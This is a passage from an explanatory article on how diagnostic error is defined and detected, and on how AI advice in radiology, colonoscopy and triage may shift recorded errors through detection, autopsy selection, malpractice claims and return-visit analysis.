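# How diagnostic error research can show whether AI advice reduces human mistakes or relocates them

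## Why a fall in recorded errors may not be a fall in errors

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that was missed, wrong or delayed when the information available allowed a better one. These errors are hard to count because the clinician who makes one often does not know it at the time. For decades, researchers have therefore relied on evidence that emerges later, such as an autopsy, a malpractice claim, a return to the emergency department or a second doctor's reading of the same scan. Each of these sources misses some errors.

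Artificial intelligence (AI) programs now advise clinicians at many points in diagnosis. They mark suspicious areas on scans, move urgent cases to the front of the queue and point out growths during bowel examinations. Comparing recorded errors before and after a hospital adopts such a program may not show whether its clinicians make fewer mistakes, because the record depends on both the number of errors and the chance that somebody finds them, and AI can alter both. AI can also relocate errors, changing their type, timing or visibility, or the cases or people involved, without a matching fall in their total number or harm.

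### Wrong in hindsight, or a missed opportunity

Khan, Bradford and colleagues acknowledge in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) that no single definition of diagnostic error is generally accepted. Under an influential definition that Mark Graber and colleagues published in 2005, a diagnosis was wrong if the doctor made it before reaching the correct one, as judged from whatever more definitive information eventually appeared. Hardeep Singh's alternative counts an error only where someone missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the evidence available at the time.

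The same case can be an error under one of the two definitions and not the other. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C whom one physician diagnoses with influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C, and a second physician orders a chest X-ray and finds pneumonia. In hindsight the first diagnosis was wrong. It was a missed opportunity if the first physician could have heard signs of pneumonia in the chest on day one, but not if the disease developed between the two visits.

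A harder case divided a panel of 21 experts. A 48-year-old woman came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Her doctor considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and suggested trying a constipation medicine first and coming back if it failed, which would spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. She returned the next day with an obstruction that needed surgery. Most of the panel would have called this a delayed diagnosis if the obstruction had looked likely at the first visit, and many would have accepted watchful waiting if it had looked very unlikely. The verdict therefore depended on how likely the obstruction had looked, which reviewers had to judge after learning the outcome. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how likely it seemed beforehand, so the missed-opportunity definition is still open to hindsight bias. Zwaan and Singh suggest that reviewers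 grade their confidence that an error occurred, for instance on a six-point scale, instead of answering yes or no.

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) defines diagnostic error from the patient's perspective, as a failure to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the health problem or to give the patient that explanation. Under this definition, a mistake that a colleague corrects in time is only a near miss. For example, a radiologist might report a clear chest X-ray, and the family doctor, looking at the same image, might spot something that needs follow-up.

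The missed-opportunity definition is fairer for comparing care with and without AI because it judges clinicians by what they could have known. But a program's output adds to what they could have known. If the program marks a faint shadow that no reviewer would have blamed a radiologist for overlooking, and the radiologist dismisses the mark, the case becomes a missed opportunity even though the patient and the image are the same. Reviewers need to apply one fixed standard to both periods, or what counts as an error will change when AI is introduced.

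### Scoring a diagnosis against the truth

To score any diagnosis, researchers need a reference standard, the best available account of what the patient really had. Comparing a yes-or-no diagnosis with that standard places it in one of four cells. The numbers here are invented and describe 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| | Disease present (200) | Disease absent (800) |
|---|---|---|
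| Clinician diagnoses the disease | 140 true positives | 40 false positives (false alarms) |
| Clinician does not diagnose it | 60 false negatives (misses) | 760 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the clinician identifies, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the clinician correctly clears, here 760 of 800, or 95%. The clinician makes 100 errors. Under the STARD 2015 reporting guideline, researchers should publish this table, because a single summary figure also depends on how many sick and healthy patients were in the sample. Many of the studies that *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* reviewed gave too few figures to reconstruct it. The table also doesn't show whether a correct diagnosis came too late.

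A count of recorded errors depends on the reference standard, which can be poor. In dental imaging, researchers often score an AI program against experts' readings of the same X-ray that the program read. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth, cites a standard of this general kind with a sensitivity of only 0.27 against examination of the tissue itself. A program could match such a standard perfectly and still miss most of the disease.

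### Recorded errors and true errors

A recorded error is one that some check has found and counted. The detection probability is the chance that a given check finds a given error. Errors of different types have different detection probabilities, so the expected total on record is a sum over types:

**recorded errors = Σ (true errors of type *k* × detection probability of type *k*)**

Suppose a hospital makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases without AI and its checks find 60% of them. After it adopts AI, it makes 90 errors per 1,000 cases and the checks find 40%.

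| Per 1,000 cases | True errors | Share found | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| With AI, small true fall | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| With AI, no true fall | 100 | 36% | 36 |

Recorded errors fall by 40%, from 60 to 36, while true errors fall by only 10%. The rest of the apparent improvement comes from weaker detection. True errors fall to 0.9 of their earlier number and the share detected falls to 0.67 of its earlier level, so recorded errors fall to 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.6, of the earlier count. In the last row, true errors do not fall at all, yet the recorded count is the same. A count of 36 could mean 60 true errors if the checks still find 60% of them, or 120 if they find 30%, so the true number can't be worked out from the count alone.

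The share of errors detected can fall even if every check works as well as before. In the earlier example, the clinician made 60 misses and 40 false alarms. If the hospital learns of errors mainly through complaints and return visits, it might find 80% of the misses, because missed disease tends to bring patients back, but only 30% of the false alarms, because few patients discover that they never had the disease. It would then record 48 misses and 12 false alarms, or 60 errors. If AI advice raises sensitivity to 91% and lowers specificity to 91%, the clinician makes 18 misses and 72 false alarms, or 90 errors. The same checks record about 14 of these misses and 22 of these false alarms, or 36 errors. Average detection falls from 60% to 40% entirely because the mix of errors has changed.

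Detection can change substantially, though in the best-documented case it improved, and that case concerned harm from hospital care in general. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) had reviewers search Medicare patients' records for harm, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) reports that hospitals failed to capture 86% of harm events in the agency's 2012 study and 49% in its 2025 study. For another 16% of events in the 2025 study, nobody could establish whether the hospital had captured them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals confirmed capturing 94 of the 266 events they answered for, or 35%, compared with at most 14% in the earlier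 study. The share of patients harmed was 27% in HHS OIG's 2010 report and 25% in its 2022 report, though its *Adverse Events* page warns that changes in method and in the Medicare population rule out a direct comparison of those rates. If events per patient held roughly steady, the hospitals' own count more than doubled with little change in what happened to patients.

How hospitals define harm affects which events they capture. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff had not considered what happened to be harm in 46% of the uncaptured events, and attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions. Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones.

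### Where errors can go

AI triage programs reorder a radiologist's worklist so that suspected emergencies come first. Because they add no radiologists, the time that flagged patients gain comes largely from longer waits for other patients. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models this effect in a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, which has cleared more than 87 such devices. A department might have a device that flags blocked large arteries in the brain but none that flags subarachnoid haemorrhage, an urgent bleed around the brain. The scan of a patient with the bleed then always goes into the lower-priority class, as it would if a device for the bleed existed but missed every case. In the simulations, triage greatly shortened waits for the targeted conditions but could substantially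 delay the diagnosis of urgent conditions that had no device.

Published trials of triage tend to report the first effect. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies in which average turnaround fell by 20.5 minutes for stroke and 12.3 minutes for clots in the lung. It lists as an open problem that the program can wrongly move a patient with the target disease down the list. An audit limited to flagged patients would miss both that patient and the one with the bleed.

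*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that an AI program used live as an additional reader in the GEMINI study helped find more cancers, but also raised the number of women recalled for further tests by 11.3%. Some of those women had the extra cancers, but most screening recalls are false alarms. A hospital that recorded only missed cancers would see the improvement but not the added false alarms. AI does not have to increase recalls, though. In a workflow the study modelled, where AI helped triage the cases it judged negative, recalls fell by 12.2% without losing any cancer that routine screening had found.

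**Errors may move to other people or later times.** If doctors come to rely on an AI program, they may make more mistakes with later patients whom they examine without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect among 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in patients or season could explain some of the drop.

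A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), not adjusted for differences between patients. The Polish study's adjusted estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but the two studies' intervals overlap and they counted different lesions. Deskilling is best treated as possible but unproven. Testing for it requires counting errors in work done without AI, which an evaluation of AI-assisted cases excludes.

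Recorded errors may fall because AI advice makes some errors harder to detect. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality cites diagnosing bronchitis in a patient who has a clot in the lung as a clear-cut error. A doctor working without AI might make this mistake hesitantly, and a colleague might question it. If a program also suggests bronchitis, the doctor may stop hesitating and the colleague sees two opinions in agreement, so the same error is less likely to be discovered. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, would add to the effect. Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt (2024), in *Framing diagnostic error*, point out that agreement among several clinicians can obscure an error until a complaint or retrospective review exposes it. They were writing about human colleagues, so extending their point to AI is an inference. Some errors go undiscovered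 with or without AI because many people recover whatever diagnosis they receive.

### Counting harm as well as errors

Some diagnostic errors harm patients much more than others. Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7% of US emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious, preventable harm as a result. At that rate, 100 errors would seriously harm about five patients. If AI cut the total to 90 but the remaining errors were more dangerous, with one in ten causing serious harm, nine patients would be seriously harmed, so the hospital would be less safe even though the true number of errors had fallen.

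A rise in detections can mislead in the same way. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covered 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% of those without. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny. For advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, the figures were 5.6% with AI and 5.7% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some of the added detections may even be overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. Overdiagnosis is not a diagnostic error, and it counts as a true positive in an accuracy table. The National Academies note that it is virtually impossible to identify in an individual, so researchers estimate it by comparing populations.

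### Eight ways of finding errors

How misleading an error record can be depends on which check produced it. *The incidence of diagnostic error in medicine* (Graber, 2013) reviewed the eight approaches researchers had used and judged whether each could measure how often errors occur.

| Approach | How it finds errors | What it tends to miss | Suited to incidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsies | Compare diagnosis in life with findings after death | Survivors, and the many deaths without an autopsy | Yes |
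| Surveys | Ask patients and clinicians about errors they know of | Errors that nobody noticed | Limited |
| Standardised patients | Send people with known conditions to doctors anonymously | Conditions outside a small, staged set | Yes |
| Second reviews | Have another specialist read the same image or sample | Errors outside image and tissue reading | Yes |
| Testing audits | Check the work of laboratories and imaging departments | Mistakes in ordering tests and acting on results | Very limited |
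| Malpractice claims | Study cases that led to a claim | The great majority of errors, which lead to none | Very limited |
| Case reviews | Search medical records by symptom or disease | Whatever nobody wrote down | Yes |
| Voluntary reports | Rely on staff to come forward | Most errors, through lack of time, reluctance or fear of a lawsuit | Yes |

The "yes" entries are generous, because Graber also concludes that none of the eight methods is well suited to measuring how often errors occur in practice, and that voluntary reporting captures only a small fraction of them. At Maine Medical Center, a doctor who encouraged colleagues to report diagnostic errors collected 36 in six months, while the hospital's standard systems identified six. A federal study of 785 hospitalised Medicare patients used five methods side by side, found serious adverse events in 13%, and classified none of them as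 a diagnostic error.

Several of the approaches give broadly similar error rates, near the 10–15% that the psychologist Arthur Elstein proposed after a career studying how doctors think. But Graber warns that each probably underestimates the true rate and that they "may identify entirely separate cohorts of errors". For example, in one study with standardised patients, the researchers knew what each patient really had, so they could work out what the doctors' errors cost. Almost none of those costs would have been apparent from the medical records alone.

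Each method has its own detection probabilities in the identity, and for some types of error they are close to zero. For example, a program that helps radiologists read scans could lower the number of errors found by second reviews while doctors kept ordering the wrong scans as often as before. A second reading of the image would not reveal that the wrong scan had been ordered. Zwaan and Singh, like AHRQ, recommend combining several methods for this reason. Combining them helps only if at least one can detect the errors that AI leaves behind or creates.

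## Autopsies and malpractice claims

Autopsies and malpractice claims can both expose a wrong diagnosis that the treating doctor never doubted. But someone has to request an autopsy after a patient dies, and a claim requires a patient or family who suspects a mistake and is willing to sue. AI advice could influence these decisions as well as the diagnoses, so it might change what autopsies and claims find even if doctors made as many errors as before.

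### How an autopsy exposes an error

*Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. His mother said that doctors had attributed similar pain to a kidney stone the year before. The emergency doctor made the same diagnosis and sent him home after two painkilling injections helped. His mother found him dead the next morning. An autopsy revealed that the doctor had missed a perforated stomach ulcer, which nobody could have known otherwise.

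A medical examiner ordered that autopsy, but most research concerns clinical autopsies, which hospital doctors request to learn why a patient died. In *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues (2012) drew a random sample of 1,800 from the 3,299 adult autopsies that Berlin pathologists had performed in five selected years between 1988 and 2008. They compared the diagnoses that the patient's doctor had written on the autopsy request form with those in the pathologist's final report. Two pathologists then graded the differences on a modified version of a scale that Lee Goldman and colleagues published in 1983, and consulted a senior pathologist when they disagreed.

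| Goldman class | What the doctor missed | What a timely diagnosis would have done |
|---|---|---|
| I (major) | A disease related to the cause of death | Changed the treatment, and possibly prolonged life or cured the patient |
| II (major) | A disease related to the cause of death | Changed the treatment, but not prolonged life |
| III (minor) | A disease with no direct relation to the death | Allowed treatment of symptoms, or of a disease that would eventually have mattered |
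| IV (minor) | A hidden disease that doctors could not have diagnosed | Nothing for the patient, though it may interest geneticists or epidemiologists |
| V | Nothing | Not applicable |
| VI | Unclassifiable, for instance because data are missing | Not applicable |

The distinction between class I and class II depends on what treatment would have achieved, which nobody observed. For a patient with several serious diseases, the graders may have little evidence for judging this. The request form can also leave out things the doctor knew, so comparing it with the autopsy may overstate how much the doctor missed.

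A discrepancy is not necessarily a diagnostic error, because the disease may have produced unusual signs or none. Wittschieber and colleagues therefore avoid the word "error" for their own findings, as do Shojania, Burton and colleagues in *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*. Autopsies also sometimes fail to establish the cause of death. Shojania, Burton and McDonald (2002), in *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, cite a survey of 248 US pathology departments in which this happened in about 5% of autopsies.

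The grading rules can also move cases between categories. In Berlin, class I discrepancies fell from 25.8% of autopsies in 1988 to 10.7% in 2008, while minor discrepancies doubled from 16.4% to 33.0%. Wittschieber and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have recorded minor findings more carefully once there were fewer major ones. A simpler possible explanation is that graders put each patient only in the most serious class that applied, so a patient with both a major and a minor discrepancy counted as major. If doctors caught the major disease, the same patient would count as minor, even though no one had made a new mistake.

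### Which deaths reach autopsy

Few deaths now lead to an autopsy. According to Shojania's commentary, US hospitals once autopsied 40–50% of patients who died of natural causes, but fewer than 6% by 1994. More than half of the hospitals in one state reported doing none in a year. Regulators dropped minimum autopsy rates, payment was a problem for hospitals and pathologists, and many young doctors never learned how to ask a family for permission. Shojania thinks the most important reason may be that doctors believe better technology has made autopsies unnecessary except in extraordinary cases.

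The remaining autopsies still find errors at a substantial rate. A 2003 review by Shojania and colleagues covered 53 autopsy series spanning 40 years. In the median series, 23.5% of autopsies found a major error and 9.0% found a class I error. Across the series, the rates ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% for major errors and from 0% to 20.7% for class I errors.

These error rates are shares of autopsies, and doctors often object that they send only puzzling deaths to the pathologist. The review tested this objection by using each hospital's autopsy rate as a measure of selection, because a hospital that autopsies fewer of its deaths has more room to select the puzzling ones. In a regression that adjusted for autopsy rate, country and type of patient, major errors fell by 19.4% per decade (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 33.8%) and class I errors by 33.4% (8.4% to 51.6%). Diagnosis had improved,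 though the size of the improvement is uncertain. Shojania's commentary gives a fall of 28.0% per decade for major errors, a figure from the team's 2002 report.

The model also predicted what a US hospital of the time would find. At the national autopsy rate of about 5%, 24.4% of autopsies would reveal a major error. If the hospital examined every death, the figure would drop to 8.4%. In a hospital with 1,000 deaths, 50 autopsies would therefore find about 12 of the 84 major errors that 1,000 autopsies would find, or roughly one in seven. For class I errors, the predictions of 6.7% and 4.1% imply that 50 autopsies would find about three out of 41. No hospital in the analysis resembled this one at both autopsy rates, so the numbers are extrapolations, but they give some idea of how likely an error is to be detected when a patient dies.

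They also suggest the doctors' objection is partly right. In the model, an autopsied death is nearly three times as likely as the average death to involve a major error, but only about 1.6 times as likely to involve a class I error, where the right diagnosis might have saved the patient.

Comparisons between hospitals suggest that selection is fairly weak. The 2005 paper by Shojania and colleagues compares three intensive care studies. A British unit that autopsied 8% of deaths found important missed diagnoses in 39% of autopsies, a French unit that autopsied 53% found them in 32%, and a Belgian unit that autopsied 93% found them in 26%. In 1988, the university hospital in East Berlin autopsied 96.6% of deaths and its counterpart in West Berlin autopsied 44.5%. The class I rate was 30.2% in the East and 23.4% in the West, a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors in the West had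 been selecting doubtful cases, their rate should have been higher. But the Western patients were about ten years older and the health systems differed, so this comparison can't rule out selection.

The 2002 report by Shojania and colleagues lists seven studies of whether doctors know which diagnoses are doubtful. Doctors' confidence was a useful guide at Leiden University Hospital, where major errors turned up in 4% of cases they had called certain, 15% of those called probable and 46% of those called uncertain. It was a much poorer guide in other studies. In Scottish hospitals, autopsies failed to confirm 25% of the diagnoses that doctors had considered certain. In Sweden, they revealed major discrepancies in 34% of confident diagnoses among patients over 70. At two Massachusetts hospitals, doctors could not predict significantly better than chance which autopsies would produce a surprise.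 Confident diagnoses therefore contain many errors, and the British studies in the list found that doctors request fewer autopsies when they are confident.

### How unexamined deaths inflate sensitivity

An error that nobody finds makes a doctor or a test look more accurate. Sensitivity depends on a count of missed cases:

**sensitivity = cases diagnosed in life ÷ (cases diagnosed in life + cases missed)**

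Researchers usually learn of missed cases from later follow-up or autopsy. If most patients who die never have an autopsy, the count of missed cases is too low and the estimated sensitivity is too high. Shojania and colleagues estimated the size of these errors in a 2005 paper.

Its worked example is aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery that can kill within hours. One hospital had diagnosed 77 cases in living patients and found another six at autopsy. It had autopsied about 14% of the patients who died, so the six cases would have represented about 43 if autopsied deaths were typical of all deaths, but they contain more errors than average. The 2003 model predicted major errors in 26% of autopsies at a hospital like this one, and in 10% if it autopsied every patient who died, so the researchers used these rates to scale down the 43.

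| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent sensitivity | 77 ÷ (77 + 6) | 93% |
| Missed cases, if autopsied deaths were typical | 6 ÷ 0.14 | about 43 |
| Allowance for selection | 0.10 ÷ 0.26 | about 0.38 |
| Missed cases after the allowance | 43 × 0.38 | about 16.5 |
| Corrected sensitivity | 77 ÷ (77 + 16.5) | 82% |

In a smaller, more recent study of aortic dissection, the same method lowered sensitivity from 86% to 74%. For active tuberculosis, sensitivity fell from 96% to 83%. The change was smallest for pulmonary embolism (a clot that blocks an artery in the lung), from 97% to 91% according to the paper's abstract, or to 94% according to its discussion.

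These corrections rely on autopsy rates obtained elsewhere, because none of the original studies reported its own, and they assume that selection works the same way for each disease as for major errors in general. The corrected sensitivity for tuberculosis could be anywhere from 42% to 91%, depending on the autopsy rate. The researchers conclude that autopsy rates below 10% are too low to assess clinical diagnosis reliably, and most hospitals are below that level. The calculation also favours the doctors, because it counts every diagnosis made in life as correct and on time and leaves out patients who died undiagnosed at home or in another hospital.

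### What AI could do to the demand for autopsies

None of these autopsy studies compared diagnoses made with AI to diagnoses made without it. Even *Major discrepancy between clinical and autopsy diagnosis* (Khaba, Maaga and Kgokong, 2026) covers autopsies from 2013 to 2018. It reports major discrepancies in 51 of 267 autopsies (19.1%) at a South African hospital. That may be an underestimate, because the researchers excluded cases with incomplete records from the 51 but not from the 267.

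The effect of AI on autopsies therefore has to be inferred, though there is some evidence for one step of the inference. If doctors request fewer autopsies when they feel sure, and a program's agreement makes them feel surer, they will request fewer autopsies after diagnoses the program agreed with, including the wrong ones. Families may also see less reason to consent. In the example of aortic dissection, suppose that the autopsy rate halves and pathologists find three missed cases instead of six. Apparent sensitivity would rise from 93% to 96%, because doctors would have diagnosed 77 of the 80 known cases before death, even though they missed as many dissections as before.

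AI could also help hospitals choose which deaths to autopsy. A hospital might request an autopsy whenever a patient dies after the doctor and the program disagreed, and it would probably find more errors per autopsy, because disagreement means at least one of them was wrong. But it would learn little about deaths in which the doctor and the program agreed on the wrong diagnosis. To compare error rates before and after adopting AI, the hospital would need to choose deaths in the same way in both periods, ideally at random, and report the share of deaths it examined.

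Such autopsies would be useful because they can reveal a missed disease even if the doctor never ordered the right scan. Wittschieber and colleagues note that pulmonary embolism is among the diagnoses doctors most often miss. Doctors had diagnosed one of the South African patients with pneumonia, and the autopsy found disease caused by blood clots.

### From error to injury to claim to payment

Researchers who study malpractice claims work mostly with closed claims, which have ended in a judgment, a settlement or some other way. Watari, Tokuda and colleagues (2020), in *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan*, searched a database of 223,218 Japanese lawsuits for terms such as "medical malpractice" and "delayed diagnosis". They found 3,430 cases, and 1,802 remained after they removed duplicates, claims against people other than physicians, and irrelevant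 disputes. Three reviewers labelled each claim as diagnostic or not, and the lead investigator checked the labels. A diagnostic error was involved in 709 claims (39.3%). The patient had died in 62.3% of these, compared with 45.5% of the other claims.

Most diagnostic errors never get into such a database. A claim requires an injury, and Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate that only about one in 20 diagnostic errors in US emergency departments causes serious, preventable harm. The patient or family must also suspect a mistake and file a claim, which few do. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) compared the hospital records of about 30,000 New York patients with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence of some kind, not only in diagnosis, had injured 280 of the patients. Eight of the 280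 filed a claim, or about 1.5% after weighting to represent the whole state.

Malpractice claims also include cases without an error. In *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. The reviewers found no error in 37% and no injury in another 3%. Payment was an imperfect guide to which claims had merit. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where an error had caused an injury and in 28% of those where the reviewers found no error.

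Researchers who count only paid claims miss even more cases. The American Medical Association (2026) notes that the vast majority of claims end without payment and that the National Practitioner Data Bank, a US source for many earlier studies, excludes them. Claims Journal (2026) reports that 31% of neurology claims at one US insurer between 2010 and 2025 led to a payment, compared with just over half of the Japanese court cases. Limiting the Japanese data to paid claims also raises the share of diagnostic claims from 39.3% to 47.5%.

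A count of malpractice claims can't give an error rate because claim files don't record how many patients doctors diagnosed. Small changes in patients' willingness to sue can also outweigh large changes in safety. If negligence injures 1,000 patients and 1.5% of them sue, there are 15 claims. If AI reduced the injuries to 900 but the share who sue rose to 2%, there would be 18 claims, a 20% increase despite a 10% fall in injuries.

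The patients and doctors in claims files are also unusual. The median patient in the Japanese study was 33 years old, far younger than most people with serious disease. Only four of the 709 diagnostic claims were recorded under radiology, where hospitals use AI extensively, although some radiologists' mistakes may have been recorded under the department that treated the patient. Even so, radiologists in Japan could become much better or much worse at reading scans without visibly changing the number of claims against radiology.

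Claims are more useful for showing which kinds of error lead to serious harm. Doctors had first told 40 of the patients in the diagnostic claims that nothing was abnormal, compared with eight in the larger group of other claims. Respiratory infections and minor stomach or bowel complaints were also common first diagnoses. A reassuring diagnosis can be dangerous in these cases, and it would be equally dangerous coming from a program.

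### What jurors make of AI advice

A hospital's log of what a program advised may become evidence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. The participants read about two radiologists, one who missed a brain bleed and one who missed a lung abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions in which there was no AI, the AI also missed the problem, or the AI flagged it.

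Jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. 2 Minute Medicine reports that in the brain bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the bleed, and 50.0% if it had agreed with the radiologist. In the lung cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 65.2%. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, the results did not differ significantly from those with no AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong.

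The way a radiologist uses the program can also affect how jurors judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors. In both versions of the case, an AI flagged a brain scan, and the radiologist wrongly dismissed the warning and missed a bleed. Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. About 53% thought so when the radiologist looked once before seeing the result and again afterwards.

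These experiments are good evidence about how people judge a short written case. But real jurors hear far more detail, and no participant had to decide whether to sue. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, also caution that findings about US jurors may not apply in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability.

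If lawyers expect real juries to react in this way, they have a reason to prefer cases in which a doctor overrode a correct warning to cases in which the doctor and the AI missed the same disease. Claims would then overrepresent errors from ignoring good advice relative to errors from following bad advice. A hospital that relied on its claims might tell its doctors to defer to the AI more often, even if bad advice was causing just as many errors. This is an inference from the experiments, and no claims study discussed here has tested it.

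Fear of such claims could also change the diagnoses. Bettelheim reports Bernstein's concern that radiologists will order more follow-up scans to protect themselves. They might miss fewer diseases, but they would also give more healthy patients false alarms. Claims would fall even though some of the errors would have shifted from missed diseases to false alarms, which seldom lead to a lawsuit.

### Claims involving AI so far

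Lawsuits over AI-assisted care have begun, but the available data are limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims with AI as a possible factor. Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* reports that claims involving AI tools rose 14% between 2022 and 2024. That figure comes from internal insurer data and is given without the number of claims or the number of patients whose care involved AI. If use of AI grew by more than 14% over the same period, claims per use fell.

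*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that a legal defence organisation serving about 95% of Canada's practising physicians received 46 calls about AI in the two years to February 2025. These calls came from doctors asking for advice or raising concerns and were not patient claims. Candello (2025), which runs a US malpractice database, has more than 12,000 diagnosis-related cases that closed between 2015 and 2024, with losses of about $4 billion. It presents them as an area where AI might reduce harm and does not attribute them to AI. Neither source compares claims after AI-assisted diagnosis with claims after unassisted diagnosis, so they can't show whether AI has made errors more or less common.

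Future claims may be harder to count because they will involve more parties. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a warning from the insurer Beazley that one injury could produce claims under malpractice, cyber, technology and general liability policies. A malpractice database would hold only some of those claims, and a researcher who added up claims under all four policies might count the same injury four times. Beazley has an interest in the warning because it sells this kind of insurance, but the counting problem arises wherever several policies cover one event.

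The law may also change who gets sued. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect physicians when AI products injure patients. The association wants responsibility to fall on manufacturers and vendors, and possibly on health systems that require doctors to use the product. Such a law could reduce malpractice claims against doctors without changing the care patients receive. Until now, developers have sometimes escaped liability. One did so in an Alabama case about a death and a screening tool for heart abnormalities, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

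Even a complete record of AI-related claims would arrive late. The median claim in the Japanese study lasted seven years, and at that pace many claims filed in 2026 would still be open in 2033. By then hospitals would probably have replaced the programs that gave the advice.

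## Later outcomes: return visits and cancers found between screenings

Many missed emergencies come to light within days, while a malpractice claim can take years. A doctor might tell a dizzy patient that the cause is a harmless inner ear problem, and a week later the patient arrives at a hospital with a stroke. Insurance and billing records contain both visits, so researchers can search for such pairs without relying on autopsies or complaints, but it is hard to tell a missed diagnosis from a coincidence.

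### Pairing a symptom with a disease

Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, describe a way to detect likely diagnostic errors from return visits in large sets of records. SPADE pairs an early visit that ended in a reassuring diagnosis with a later one that revealed a dangerous disease. The disease must plausibly explain the early symptoms and tend to get worse soon if untreated. Their main example is dizziness and stroke. A minor stroke can cause dizziness with no other obvious sign, and the risk of a major stroke is then high for about 30 days.

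Researchers can look back from a disease to earlier visits or forward from a symptom to later outcomes. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, looked back from 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. In 12.7% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous 30 days with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. The odds of a dizziness diagnosis at these visits were 2.4 times those expected from emergency visits in general, and the odds of a headache diagnosis were 1.9 times those expected. Back pain and abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause, were less common than expected. Visits for dizziness and headache clustered in the few days before the stroke, while visits for back and abdominal pain were spread evenly over the month.

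A forward-looking analysis follows everyone sent home with a symptom and counts the diseases that later appear. Liberman and Newman-Toker describe a study of about 30,000 patients whom emergency doctors had discharged with dizziness they judged harmless. Stroke admissions rose well above their usual rate in the following weeks, but heart attacks did not. If the dizzy patients had just been in worse health than other people, heart attacks should have risen as well.

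Looking back gives the share of stroke patients whom a doctor had recently sent home, while looking forward gives the share of dizzy patients who went on to have a stroke. A hospital needs the second figure to judge whether AI has made its handling of dizziness safer. It also needs many patients, because the harms SPADE detects typically follow only 0.2% to 2% of visits. Liberman and Newman-Toker recommend at least 50 to 100 such events, which means 5,000 to 50,000 visits.

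The result also depends heavily on which early diagnoses count. When Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only dizziness and headache, the share of stroke admissions with a probable earlier miss was 1.2%, compared with 12.7% when they counted every unrelated diagnosis. The narrow count leaves out a stroke that a doctor mistook for a stomach infection, but the broad count includes patients who went to hospital with a sprained ankle and happened to have a stroke three weeks later.

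### Subtracting the coincidences

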